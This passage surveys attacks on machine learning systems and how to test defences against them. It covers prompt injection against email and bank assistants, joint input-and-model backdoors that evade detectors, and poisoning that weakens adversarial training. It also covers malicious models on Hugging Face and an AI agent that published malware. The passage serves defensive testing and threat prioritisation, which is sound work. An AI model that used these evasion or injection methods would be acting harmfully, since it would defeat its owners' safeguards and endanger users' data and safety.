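But OpenAI measured the 4% with the attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had trained against, so a different attacker might do better. On the hardest of the attacks and types of task that Wallace and colleagues held back from training, GPT-5.6 withstood between about 50% and 89% of attempts.

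More training data doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Wallace and colleagues had a related problem when their attacker, trained against only one defender, settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders produced more varied attacks.

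### Limiting what the agent may do

Permissions limit the damage when the model follows a hostile instruction. The office assistant's software could let it summarise any email but send messages only to addresses that the employee typed in the current request. Ordinary program code would enforce this rule, so the assistant could not break it, whatever text an email contained.

Dziemian and colleagues argue for defences of this kind because the weaknesses they found were widely shared. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Retraining a model against that template would leave it exposed to the next one, but the rule about addresses would still work.

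This restriction would make the assistant less useful, since it could no longer reply to a new customer unless the employee typed the address. Asking the employee to approve each message would restore that ability, but people who approve dozens of messages a day may stop reading them. Permissions also have to cover combinations of actions. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are routine administrative steps individually but together amount to a ransomware attack.

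Systems that score the risk of an agent's actions before allowing them, such as *RATION*, also need adaptive testing. Against *RATION*, a fixed attack written with knowledge of the system did worse than the benchmark's standard attack, but some adaptive attacks with up to 200 runs per task succeeded.

Limits on actions cannot stop an attack that only changes what the agent tells the user. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks made Claude Sonnet 5 change something in an application 7.90% of the time, but corrupted its answer 40.57% of the time. In a system that gives medical advice, the harm comes from the answer. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for such systems. It relies on the finding that a model often rejects an injected claim when asked to judge it against the patient's observations. The defence lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from between 54% and 84% to between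 27% and 35%. The attacker did not know about the defence and could revise the text only five times, so a better-prepared attacker would probably succeed more often.

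## Testing attacks and defences from several stages together

The tests described so far try one attack on one model. But some attackers can attack at two stages, and most owners install more than one defence. For instance, the maker of the hospital's downloaded classifier could alter the model before releasing it and later submit an altered X-ray through a clinic. An assessor needs to know whether the two attacks achieve more together than they would separately, and whether a defence against one attack makes another easier.

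### Altering the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who wants an image classifier to give one chosen picture a chosen wrong label, and who can change both the picture and the model. In the terms of the common framework, the attacker solves

minimise over x′ and w′: I_A + λ × (change to the picture) + ν × (changed answers on other pictures).

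The original model classifies the original picture correctly, so an attacker must change the picture, the model or both. Changing the picture makes it less faithful to the original, while changing the model makes the attack less narrow, because other pictures may also get new labels. A successful attack can therefore leave the picture untouched or avoid side effects on other pictures, but not both.

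The best picture and the best model depend on each other, so the method alternates between them. It first holds the model fixed and uses PGD to move the picture towards the attacker's label. It then holds the picture fixed and retrains the model on the original training data mixed with copies of the altered picture, which carry the attacker's label. The process typically converges in fewer than 20 rounds.

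Pang and colleagues ran the attack on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, 20 classes of ImageNet, traffic signs and photographs of skin lesions. They expressed each measure of the attack as a fraction of its value when an attacker uses one method alone. An input score of 0.2, for example, means the attack changes the picture a fifth as much as an attack on the picture alone would need to.

On the skin lesions, altering only the picture at a cost of 0.2 gave the attacker's label an average probability of about 0.25, and altering only the model at the same cost gave about 0.4. The joint attack, with both costs at 0.2, gave more than 0.8. It should beat either attack alone because it makes both changes. A stricter baseline would combine a picture and a model that were altered separately.

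A small change of one kind also greatly reduced the amount needed of the other. On traffic signs, increasing the input change from 0 to 0.05 removed nearly half of the side effects on other pictures. The absolute reduction was tiny, because altering the model alone lowered accuracy on traffic signs by only 0.27 percentage points. On the ImageNet classes it lowered accuracy by 3.83 points, so an attacker would have more reason to split the change between the input and the model.

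Pang and colleagues use geometry to explain why changing both the picture and the model mislabels fewer other pictures than changing the model alone. Altering the model pushes the boundary between two classes outwards in a dome that just reaches the chosen picture, and any other picture inside the dome changes its label too. If the attacker first moves the picture part of the way to the boundary, a lower dome is enough. Halving the height of a shallow dome reduces its volume to about a quarter in three dimensions and about a forty-fifth in ten. Real boundaries are not spheres, so this explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

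### What the joint attack does to single-stage tests

An attacker who splits the change between the input and the model can choose which kind of detector is more likely to catch the attack. On the ImageNet classes, as the change to the input grew from 0 to 0.35, a detector of unusual inputs went from catching 17% of attacks to 53%, while the detection rate of a method that looks for unusual models fell from 63% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who chose an input change of 0.23 kept detection rates at 29% and 43% for two input detectors and 29% for the model detector.

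The joint attack still worked after Pang and colleagues defended the altered models by training them further on adversarial examples. For the skin lesions, PGD then succeeded less than 40% of the time even at its largest budget, so a tester who ran only PGD would have reported a clear improvement. But the pictures that the attacker had prepared together with the model still succeeded almost 80% of the time, with a budget 30 times smaller.

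The same method improves ordinary backdoors by adjusting the sticker and the model in turn instead of fixing the sticker first. With a sticker 0.4 times as wide as the traffic-sign picture, this lowered the Neural Cleanse score by more than 2, which can be enough to change whether the model is flagged as backdoored. Pang and colleagues then combined Neural Cleanse with STRIP, a detector that blends each input with ordinary pictures and flags it if the model's answers stay unusually certain. The combination did better than STRIP alone, but by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

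Bit flips allow a similar exchange: in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, a large enough trigger usually needed no flips at all.

All of these attacks require an attacker who can both alter the model and submit inputs to it. The maker of a downloaded model may be able to do both. A clinic that can only send X-rays to a classifier that has not been tampered with gains nothing from the joint method.

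### Poisoning the data that a defence learns from

An attacker can also act early to weaken a defence that the owner applies later. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, changed every CIFAR-10 training picture by at most 8/255 per pixel and left the labels correct. When the owner then ran adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, so an owner who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness.

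Suppose a faint texture is 5 brightness levels above average in pictures of pandas and 5 below in pictures of ostriches. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels can reverse the texture, so the model learns to ignore it. If an attacker strengthens the texture in the training pictures by 8 levels, to 13, adversarial training can remove only 8 and leaves 5, so the model learns to rely on it. In use, ordinary panda pictures have only the original 5 levels, so an adversarial change of 8 reverses the texture the model relies on.

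The remedy is a larger training budget. With a budget of 14/255, accuracy under AutoAttack recovered to 48.63%, and clean accuracy was 80.00%. Tao and colleagues also proved that training with twice the poisoner's budget is always enough if the training minimises the worst-case error. The attack needs control of most of the data. When 80% of the pictures were clean, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% with entirely clean data.

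### Three experiments on adversarial training and backdoors

In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training made image classifiers more vulnerable to a backdoor, even though it is meant to keep a model's answer the same when someone alters the input slightly. They put a small sticker on training pictures that already belonged to the target class and kept the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 0% to 48.9%, but it also raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9%. On ImageNet, the backdoor's success rate rose from 3.9% to 65.4%. Even a one-pixel sticker worked 69.8% of the time on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, compared with 31.1% on an ordinary one.

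*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) reports nearly the opposite result on handwritten digits. The trigger, a faint X in the corner, worked on essentially every digit after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it worked at most 6% of the time, whichever digit was the target, even when 30% of the training examples were poisoned.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of adversarial training in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. One trains the model against changes to pixel values, and the other, spatial adversarial training, trains it against small shifts in pixel positions. Spatial training stopped backdoors triggered by stickers but not those triggered by patterns blended across the whole picture. Training against changes to pixel values stopped the blended patterns but often failed to stop the stickers.

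| Study and data | Trigger and labels | Trained against | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, digits | Sticker, correct labels | Pixel values, up to 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Sticker, correct labels | Pixel values, up to 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Manoj and Blum, digits | Faint X, wrong labels | Pixel values, up to 0.3 | 100% | At most 6% |
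| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Sticker, correct labels | Moved pixels | 100% | 3.03% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Blended pattern, wrong labels | Pixel values, up to 4/255 | 98.47% | 4.56% |

### Why the results differ

Two of these experiments used the same digits and the same budget of 0.3, so neither the digits nor the budget can explain the disagreement, but their triggers differed. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3, so PGD could erase it from a poisoned digit during training or draw it on a clean one, and the X then no longer predicted the label. A solid sticker can change a dark pixel by far more than 0.3, so no alteration within the budget can remove it.

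The two studies also labelled their poisoned examples differently. Manoj and Blum gave their poisoned digits wrong labels, so a 7 with a faint X might be labelled 0. Adversarial training requires the model to give that same label to every image within 0.3 of the poisoned one, including the original 7, which conflicts with the clean 7s in the training set. The model mostly failed to learn the poisoned examples. Its error on the training set was 2% without poison, 7% when 5% of the examples were poisoned, and 33% when 30% were. Manoj and Blum suggest treating an unexpectedly high error in adversarial training as a sign of poisoned data. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, every label was correct, so the poison didn't create this conflict or the high error that would reveal it.

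This explains why the sticker still works after adversarial training, but not why it works better. Weng and colleagues examined which pixels most influenced each model's answer and found that the robust model relied more on features a person would recognise. Adversarial training stops a model from relying on the faint textures that an ordinary model uses. A sticker that brightens a pixel by 200 levels still stands out by 192 after an adversarial change of 8 levels, so it becomes one of the few reliable clues left.

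"Trade-off" may be too strong a word for these findings. NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, published a summary of the reviews that questioned how the paper phrased its findings and suggested that robust models use different features and therefore pick up triggers that always appear with the correct class. One result in the paper supports this doubt. Adding noise-reducing layers to an ordinary CIFAR-10 model raised backdoor success to 99.6% without improving robustness, since accuracy under PGD stayed at zero.

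The size of the budget also matters. Gao and colleagues found that training against larger pixel changes strengthened the sticker backdoor up to a budget of 12/255, where it worked 100% of the time. At 16/255 its success fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. The account above doesn't explain this fall, because a sticker still changes pixels by far more than 16/255. It also doesn't fully explain the results for blended patterns, many of which exceed the budget that stopped them. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues report that a budget of 8/255 nearly eliminated backdoors that used patterns with a weight of up to 15%, which can shift a pixel by as much as 38/255.

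Adversarial training therefore does not establish that a model is safe from backdoors. The supplier should say which input changes the model was trained to resist, and the tester should try at least one sticker and one faint pattern as triggers, with both correct and wrong labels.

### Effects on other backdoor defences

Adversarial training can also change how well other defences work. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that look for poisoned pictures before the final training. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the filters found 81.6% and 100% of the poisoned pictures when these were wrongly labelled and the network had ordinary training. They found only 50.1% and 48.2% when the poisoned pictures were correctly labelled and the network had adversarial training. Half of the target class was poisoned in the experiment with adversarial training, so removing as many pictures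 as were poisoned, chosen at random from that class, would find about 50% of them.

A defence that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it worked better on the adversarially trained models. When the trigger was a complicated watermark pattern on CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor still worked after the defence 39.3% of the time in the ordinarily trained model and 1.2% of the time in the adversarially trained one.

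Both comparisons changed the labels and the training method at once, so neither shows how much adversarial training contributed. A tester who repeats them should change the labels and the training method separately.

### Defences meant to stop both attacks

Gao and colleagues combined their two kinds of adversarial training because a defender rarely knows the trigger's form. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also reduced average accuracy on clean pictures from 94.41% to 81.60%. A rival method, which repairs a finished model with a small set of clean pictures, left a higher attack success rate of 7.77% but kept accuracy at 88.20%, so an owner who has clean pictures might reasonably prefer it.

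On CIFAR-100 the combination lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and one blended pattern still worked 22.88% of the time. The combination allowed pixel values to change by only 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, so the low backdoor figures don't show that the model would also withstand a standard test with altered inputs.

In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) altered 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures just enough to make a trained model with a backdoor misclassify them, without aiming for any particular label. The model classified more than 40% of the altered pictures as the backdoor's target class. With a clean model, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes. The altered pictures also produced activations inside the backdoored model much like those produced by pictures with the trigger.

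Their defence uses this similarity. It makes adversarial examples from a small extra set of pictures and trains the model to label them correctly. Because the correct labels come from every class, this is much like training it on the trigger with many different labels, which weakens the trigger's link to the target class. As the backdoor fades, the same procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training. The method also filters the extra set as it goes, so the set can include some poisoned pictures.

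This need not conflict with the results of Weng and colleagues, who ran adversarial training on the poisoned data, where every example with the sticker had the target label. Niu and colleagues run it after the poisoning, on a different and mostly clean set. However, the joint attack by Pang and colleagues survived adversarial training done after the poisoning, so a supplier who relies on this repair should test it against a trigger that the attacker optimised together with the model.

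### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Some owners plant a harmless backdoor on purpose, as a watermark. They keep a set of secret inputs, and a model that gives the planted answers to them is probably a copy of theirs. A defence that removes backdoors may remove watermarks too. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved a general result about this conflict. For every classification task that meets their assumptions, at least one of these exists:

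- **A watermark.** The owner can release an accurate model and keep secret inputs that look ordinary. Anyone who starts from that model with limited computing power gets many of them wrong, but someone with more computing power can get them right by training independently.
- **A defence.** The defender can train an accurate model that, whatever the attacker sends, either makes few errors or detects the attack. It rarely raises an alarm over ordinary inputs.
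- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool every defender with the same computing power.

The proof sets up a game between someone who plants watermarks and someone who tries to remove them. A defender can use a good remover as a defence by running it on each batch of inputs and raising an alarm if its answers differ too often from the model's. If no remover is good enough, the secret inputs defeat everyone who starts from the released model. They are a watermark if a defender with more computing power can still answer them correctly, and a transferable attack otherwise.

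The theorem assumes two labels, a fixed source of ordinary inputs, and a task that someone can learn with a known amount of computation, S. The watermark and the defence have to hold only against opponents with somewhat less computation than the square root of S. The attacker may send any input that looks ordinary, not just a slightly altered one, and the defender may refuse to answer. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender facing an attacker who can use T computation should plan to use about T², which soon becomes impractical as T grows.

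They used encryption to build a task with a transferable attack. Half of its inputs are encrypted, and the attacker encrypts a case close to the boundary between the labels. The defender can't tell this hard case from the other encrypted inputs. Simpler tasks, in which the correct rule comes from a sufficiently limited class, always have a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of those tasks also have a watermark, so the theorem doesn't imply that a robust model must be open to backdoors. It also doesn't establish which of the three exists for the hospital's chest X-rays.

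### A grid for testing defences together

The practical answer is to rerun every family of attack each time the owner adds a defence. For the hospital's classifier, the grid could look like this:

| Defence just added | Poisoned data | Changed weights | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the training data | Success should fall; include correctly labelled triggers | Repeat the bit search, because retraining produces new weights | Compare with a model trained on unfiltered data |
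| Adversarial training | Success may rise for stickers and fall for faint patterns | Count the flips again; no direction assumed | Robust accuracy should rise; use a stronger attack than the one in training |
| Trigger removal | Try the known trigger, then one optimised together with the model | Repeat the bit search | Robust accuracy may move either way |
| Rounding to eight-bit weights | Test after rounding, which can activate a backdoor | Search again in the new number format | Add an attack that uses only queries, in case rounding hides gradients |

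The first row should give results for the model with no defence, and every row should include clean accuracy. Each later row keeps the defences from the rows above it, so the last row describes the system the hospital will use. If a result gets worse, the tester can remove earlier defences one by one to find which combination caused it.

The tester has to insert the poisoned examples before the new defence acts and then repeat the training. Adding adversarial training to an already backdoored model is a different test, as the contrast between Weng and colleagues and Niu and colleagues shows. With two triggers, three random seeds and five versions of the model, the poisoning column needs 30 training runs. That is feasible for a fine-tuned X-ray classifier, but a large language model would need the substitutes already described for poisoning tests, which take less compute.

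The experiments above compare backdoors with altered inputs and don't count bit flips, so the weight column needs its own measurement. The tester can run the same bit-flip search on the model before and after adversarial training, with the same chosen X-rays and the same limit on side effects. The change in the number of flips belongs in the grid, even if the defence doesn't involve memory.

Threat models with an attacker at two stages need one more column, for the joint attack. If the maker of the downloaded classifier could also get X-rays to it, the tester alters the model and an X-ray together, hands over the model, lets the hospital's staff apply all their defences, and then submits the X-ray. For the office assistant, the tester plants a harmless trigger during fine-tuning and later sends it in an email that also contains a hostile instruction. The tester also sends the trigger and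 the instruction separately, because without those two controls there is no way to tell whether combining them helped the attack.

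## Deciding which attacks matter for a given system

An owner who runs all these tests may find many attacks that work and have too little money to stop them all. Which to address first depends on who could carry out each attack against this system, what resources they would need and how much harm it would do. Real incidents are useful evidence, as long as the owner distinguishes crimes from researchers' demonstrations.

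### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Spammers have the longest record of attacking machine learning systems. They were already disguising messages to get past filters in 2004, but the best-known figures on filters trained on poisoned data come from experiments.

Attackers also upload harmful models to public repositories. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. One attacker had added a remote-control program for Windows to two model files, after the last weight, in a part of the file that model-loading software does not read. The attacker later rewrote the chat template, a small program in the file that prepares each conversation for the model, so that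 the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the hidden program. In another attacker's models, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. This resembles a backdoor when the model is used, but checking only the weights would not reveal it.

The scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it couldn't have found a backdoor trained into the weights. The figure of five in 3.27 million is therefore not an estimate of how common such backdoors are, and it is also a poor guide to how far one bad model can spread. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its loading script installed software that steals information from Windows machines.

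There is more evidence of prompt injection, though little of it shows an attack that worked. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. The sites' own operators wrote about 81% of the instructions. Many told any AI that read the page to produce random numbers or stop with an error. Others declared the page the authoritative source on some topic and told the AI to trust no other. Such text could reach training data, but the study doesn't show that it has changed any trained model. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise such pages, the models obeyed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

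Google ran a similar scan and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and notices meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Some of the attempts are plainly criminal. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case where this worked on a deployed ad checker. A phishing campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda is closer to the hypothetical office assistant case. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the emails had a dangerous attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how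 widespread the campaign was.

Researchers have also attacked real products. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, put an instruction in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it delivered a personalised phishing message. This is a security vendor's account of its own work, but it gives a rare real figure for what an attack costs. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports a demonstration in which the assistant Grok sent users' private data to an outside address.

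There appears to be no public report of a criminal flipping bits in a deployed model's weights. Researchers carried out all the GPU attacks of 2025 and 2026.

### What practitioners report

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered. Of these, 17.3% said that someone had circumvented their AI system, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three cases involved misleading inputs. In two of those, both concerning self-driving vehicles, the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The other two were poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the work.

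Practitioners who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. One worked with data from the company's own clinical studies and thought interference very unlikely. Outsiders might not be able to reach the hypothetical hospital's X-rays either, but the people who sabotaged the labels had access as part of their job.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, of 271 practitioners, and compares the access that researchers assume attackers have with the access that companies actually give. Companies typically let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, or give them no access at all. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers can alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than is realistic. Their conclusion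 about training data is less reassuring in light of the later poisoning experiments, in which a simple backdoor needed only a tiny share of the training text.

Both surveys recruited volunteers through personal contacts and online communities, so their percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that research has drifted away from these tactics. For their 2023 conference talk, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a phishing website detector in use, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the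 training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

Their explanation is that an attacker picks the cheapest method that works, and often has to get past other defences as well as the model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the first are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Query counts are also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

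Four years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) made the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders can neither access the model's gradients nor query it.

One reply is that successful attacks would go unnoticed. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any page that an attacker had altered well enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their machine learning systems.

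Another reply is that automation is making attacks easier. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published models designed to steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face showed no warning for one of them. But the agent also ran the malware on its own machine and published its own keys, and investigators found no sign of a real victim, so automated attacks are not yet necessarily effective. Google expects injection attacks on the web to become more common and more sophisticated as attackers automate their work.

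The dispute over gradients matters less than it seems for setting priorities, because an attacker can make random changes and keep the best ones, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Random word replacements did about as well as gradients against agents in AgentDojo. Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about what most attackers do today, though they concede that they can't yet prove it, so an owner should test the crude attacks first. But the lack of reports is weak evidence wherever a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake, such as a misread X-ray.

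### Reading a test that found nothing

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5% when p is 2.95%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and nothing lower. For other numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by the number gives a good approximation:

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest success rate not ruled out |
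|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true success rate is 3%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant reveal a secret file by emailing it. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people and never leaked the secret. Dividing 3 by 6,000 suggests an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate. But one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and for part of the test the assistant read emails in batches, so an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. After about 500 emails, it noted that it was probably taking part in a security exercise.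 If the 6,000 emails contained only 60 distinct ideas, the limit would be about 5%.

The attackers also got almost no feedback, because the assistant had instructions not to reply. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and when it operated a screen, attacks succeeded far more often after many tries than on the first. Irarrázaval's result is therefore good evidence about strangers who send one email and hear nothing back, but it is weak evidence about attackers who can try repeatedly and see what works.

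Even when test attempts are independent, the tester learns only about attacks drawn in the same way, whereas a real attacker chooses which attack to use. Suppose a hostile email could be worded in 1,000 ways, of which ten always work and the rest never do. A tester who tries 100 at random, with repeats allowed, has a 37% chance of finding none of the ten. An attacker who has already found one of them on a copy of the assistant can use it and succeed every time.

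For this reason Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless. He is right if the attacker can search for the remaining 1%, but his judgment is too harsh if the attacker gets no feedback. Such an attacker would have to send about 100 emails on average to get one past the filter, and the company may notice the other 99.

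A useful test report gives the number of attempts, how many different attack ideas they covered, who chose them and what feedback that person received. For example, "no success in 200 attempts by a tester who saw every reply" is much more informative than "0%".

### Priorities for the hospital

Many risk assessments score each threat for likelihood and harm and multiply the scores. This can put a disastrous attack that nobody is able to carry out level with a minor one that happens weekly. It is safer to begin with access, then ask what the attack costs compared with easier ways to the same end, and use harm and the chance of detection to decide between threats that remain close. For the hospital's X-ray classifier, that gives this order:

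| Rank | Attack | Access | Cost to the attacker | Harm | Chance that the hospital notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious code or a backdoor in the downloaded model | Anyone who publishes a model that the engineers choose | Low for code, higher for a backdoor | Stolen patient data, or urgent cases marked routine | Fair for code, poor for a backdoor |
| 2 | Poisoned X-rays or labels | Staff who label or store X-rays | Low | Delays for many patients | Fair if a second radiologist checks |
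| 3 | Edited weights | Administrators at the hospital or cloud company | Low | Delays for many patients | Good with a recorded hash |
| 4 | Altered X-ray | People who handle the files, or a clinic | Moderate | Usually one patient at a time | Poor until a radiologist reads it |
| 5 | Flipped bits | Perhaps another customer on the same GPU | High on well-protected hardware | The whole classifier | Fair, through memory errors |

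The downloaded model comes first because attackers already publish harmful ones. The most likely threat is ordinary malware, which belongs to none of the three families of attack, so a team that tested only for backdoors would miss it. A setting that blocks code in downloaded models isn't enough either. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code despite the recommended setting. The engineers should scan the whole file and load it first on a machine without patient data. The downloaded model would drop to the middle of the table if its maker could document its training and the hospital had checked the file.

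Staff could easily poison labels, and administrators could easily edit weights. A hash check exposes edited weights, but a wrong label can pass as an honest mistake. If the hospital began retraining automatically on X-rays and labels from outside clinics, poisoning would become the top threat, because many more people would have access to the training data.

An altered X-ray ranks lower mainly because few people would gain from hiding a stranger's illness. A clinic might want to make routine cases look urgent so that the hospital reads its patients' X-rays sooner, but it could probably get the same result by phoning to ask. If the hospital stopped accepting such requests, or paid clinics more for urgent cases, this attack would rank higher.

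Flipped bits rank last on the assumption that the cloud company gives each customer separate memory and has ECC and the IOMMU switched on. If customers instead take turns on an A6000 with ECC off, the threat should rank first, because researchers have taken over that card in about a minute, and an attacker who did so could reach far more than the classifier. Finding out takes one email to the cloud company, so the hospital should ask at once.

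### Priorities for the mail assistant

| Rank | Attack | Access | Cost to the attacker | Harm | Chance that the company notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile email | Any sender | Almost nothing | Leaked mail, false payment requests | Fair for forwarding, poor for a misleading summary |
| 2 | Poisoned training data | Anyone who publishes pages that the provider collects | Moderate, with an uncertain result | Possibly every customer | Poor |
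| 3 | Tampering with training or weights at the provider | The provider's staff and suppliers, or an intruder | High for an outsider | Every customer | Poor |
| 4 | Flipped bits | Someone who can run programs on the provider's servers | High | Wrong or senseless answers for many customers | Fair |

The hostile email clearly ranks first. Anyone can send one, criminals have started to, and the bank transfer shows how little an attempt can cost. A good test result shouldn't lower its rank for long. Gavish (2026), a member of the team that protects such an assistant, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers don't solve this problem once and move on. The company can reduce the harm from these attacks more reliably than their success rate. If the assistant can't send mail, the worst remaining outcome is a misleading summary, such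 as one that makes a fraudulent invoice look urgent. Barracuda recommends that a person approve every payment and every change to a supplier's details, which would limit that damage too.

Poisoning ranks second because so many people can publish a web page, but it ranks well below hostile emails. To use a backdoor, the attacker would have to get a trigger into an email, and anyone who can do that can put a hostile instruction there instead. The gap would narrow if defences against hostile emails became very good, because a short trigger that looks harmless might then get through where an instruction would not. It would narrow sooner if the company fine-tuned the assistant on its incoming mail, because every sender could then supply both the poison and the trigger. Poisoning would then need testing alongside hostile emails.

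The company can't test the last two threats itself, but it can ask the provider who can change the weights, how the provider would detect a change, and whether outsiders run programs on the same machines. If they do, the hardware questions from the hospital's case apply here too. After a confirmed break-in at the provider, tampering with the model would be the top concern until the provider had compared the weights with a trusted copy.
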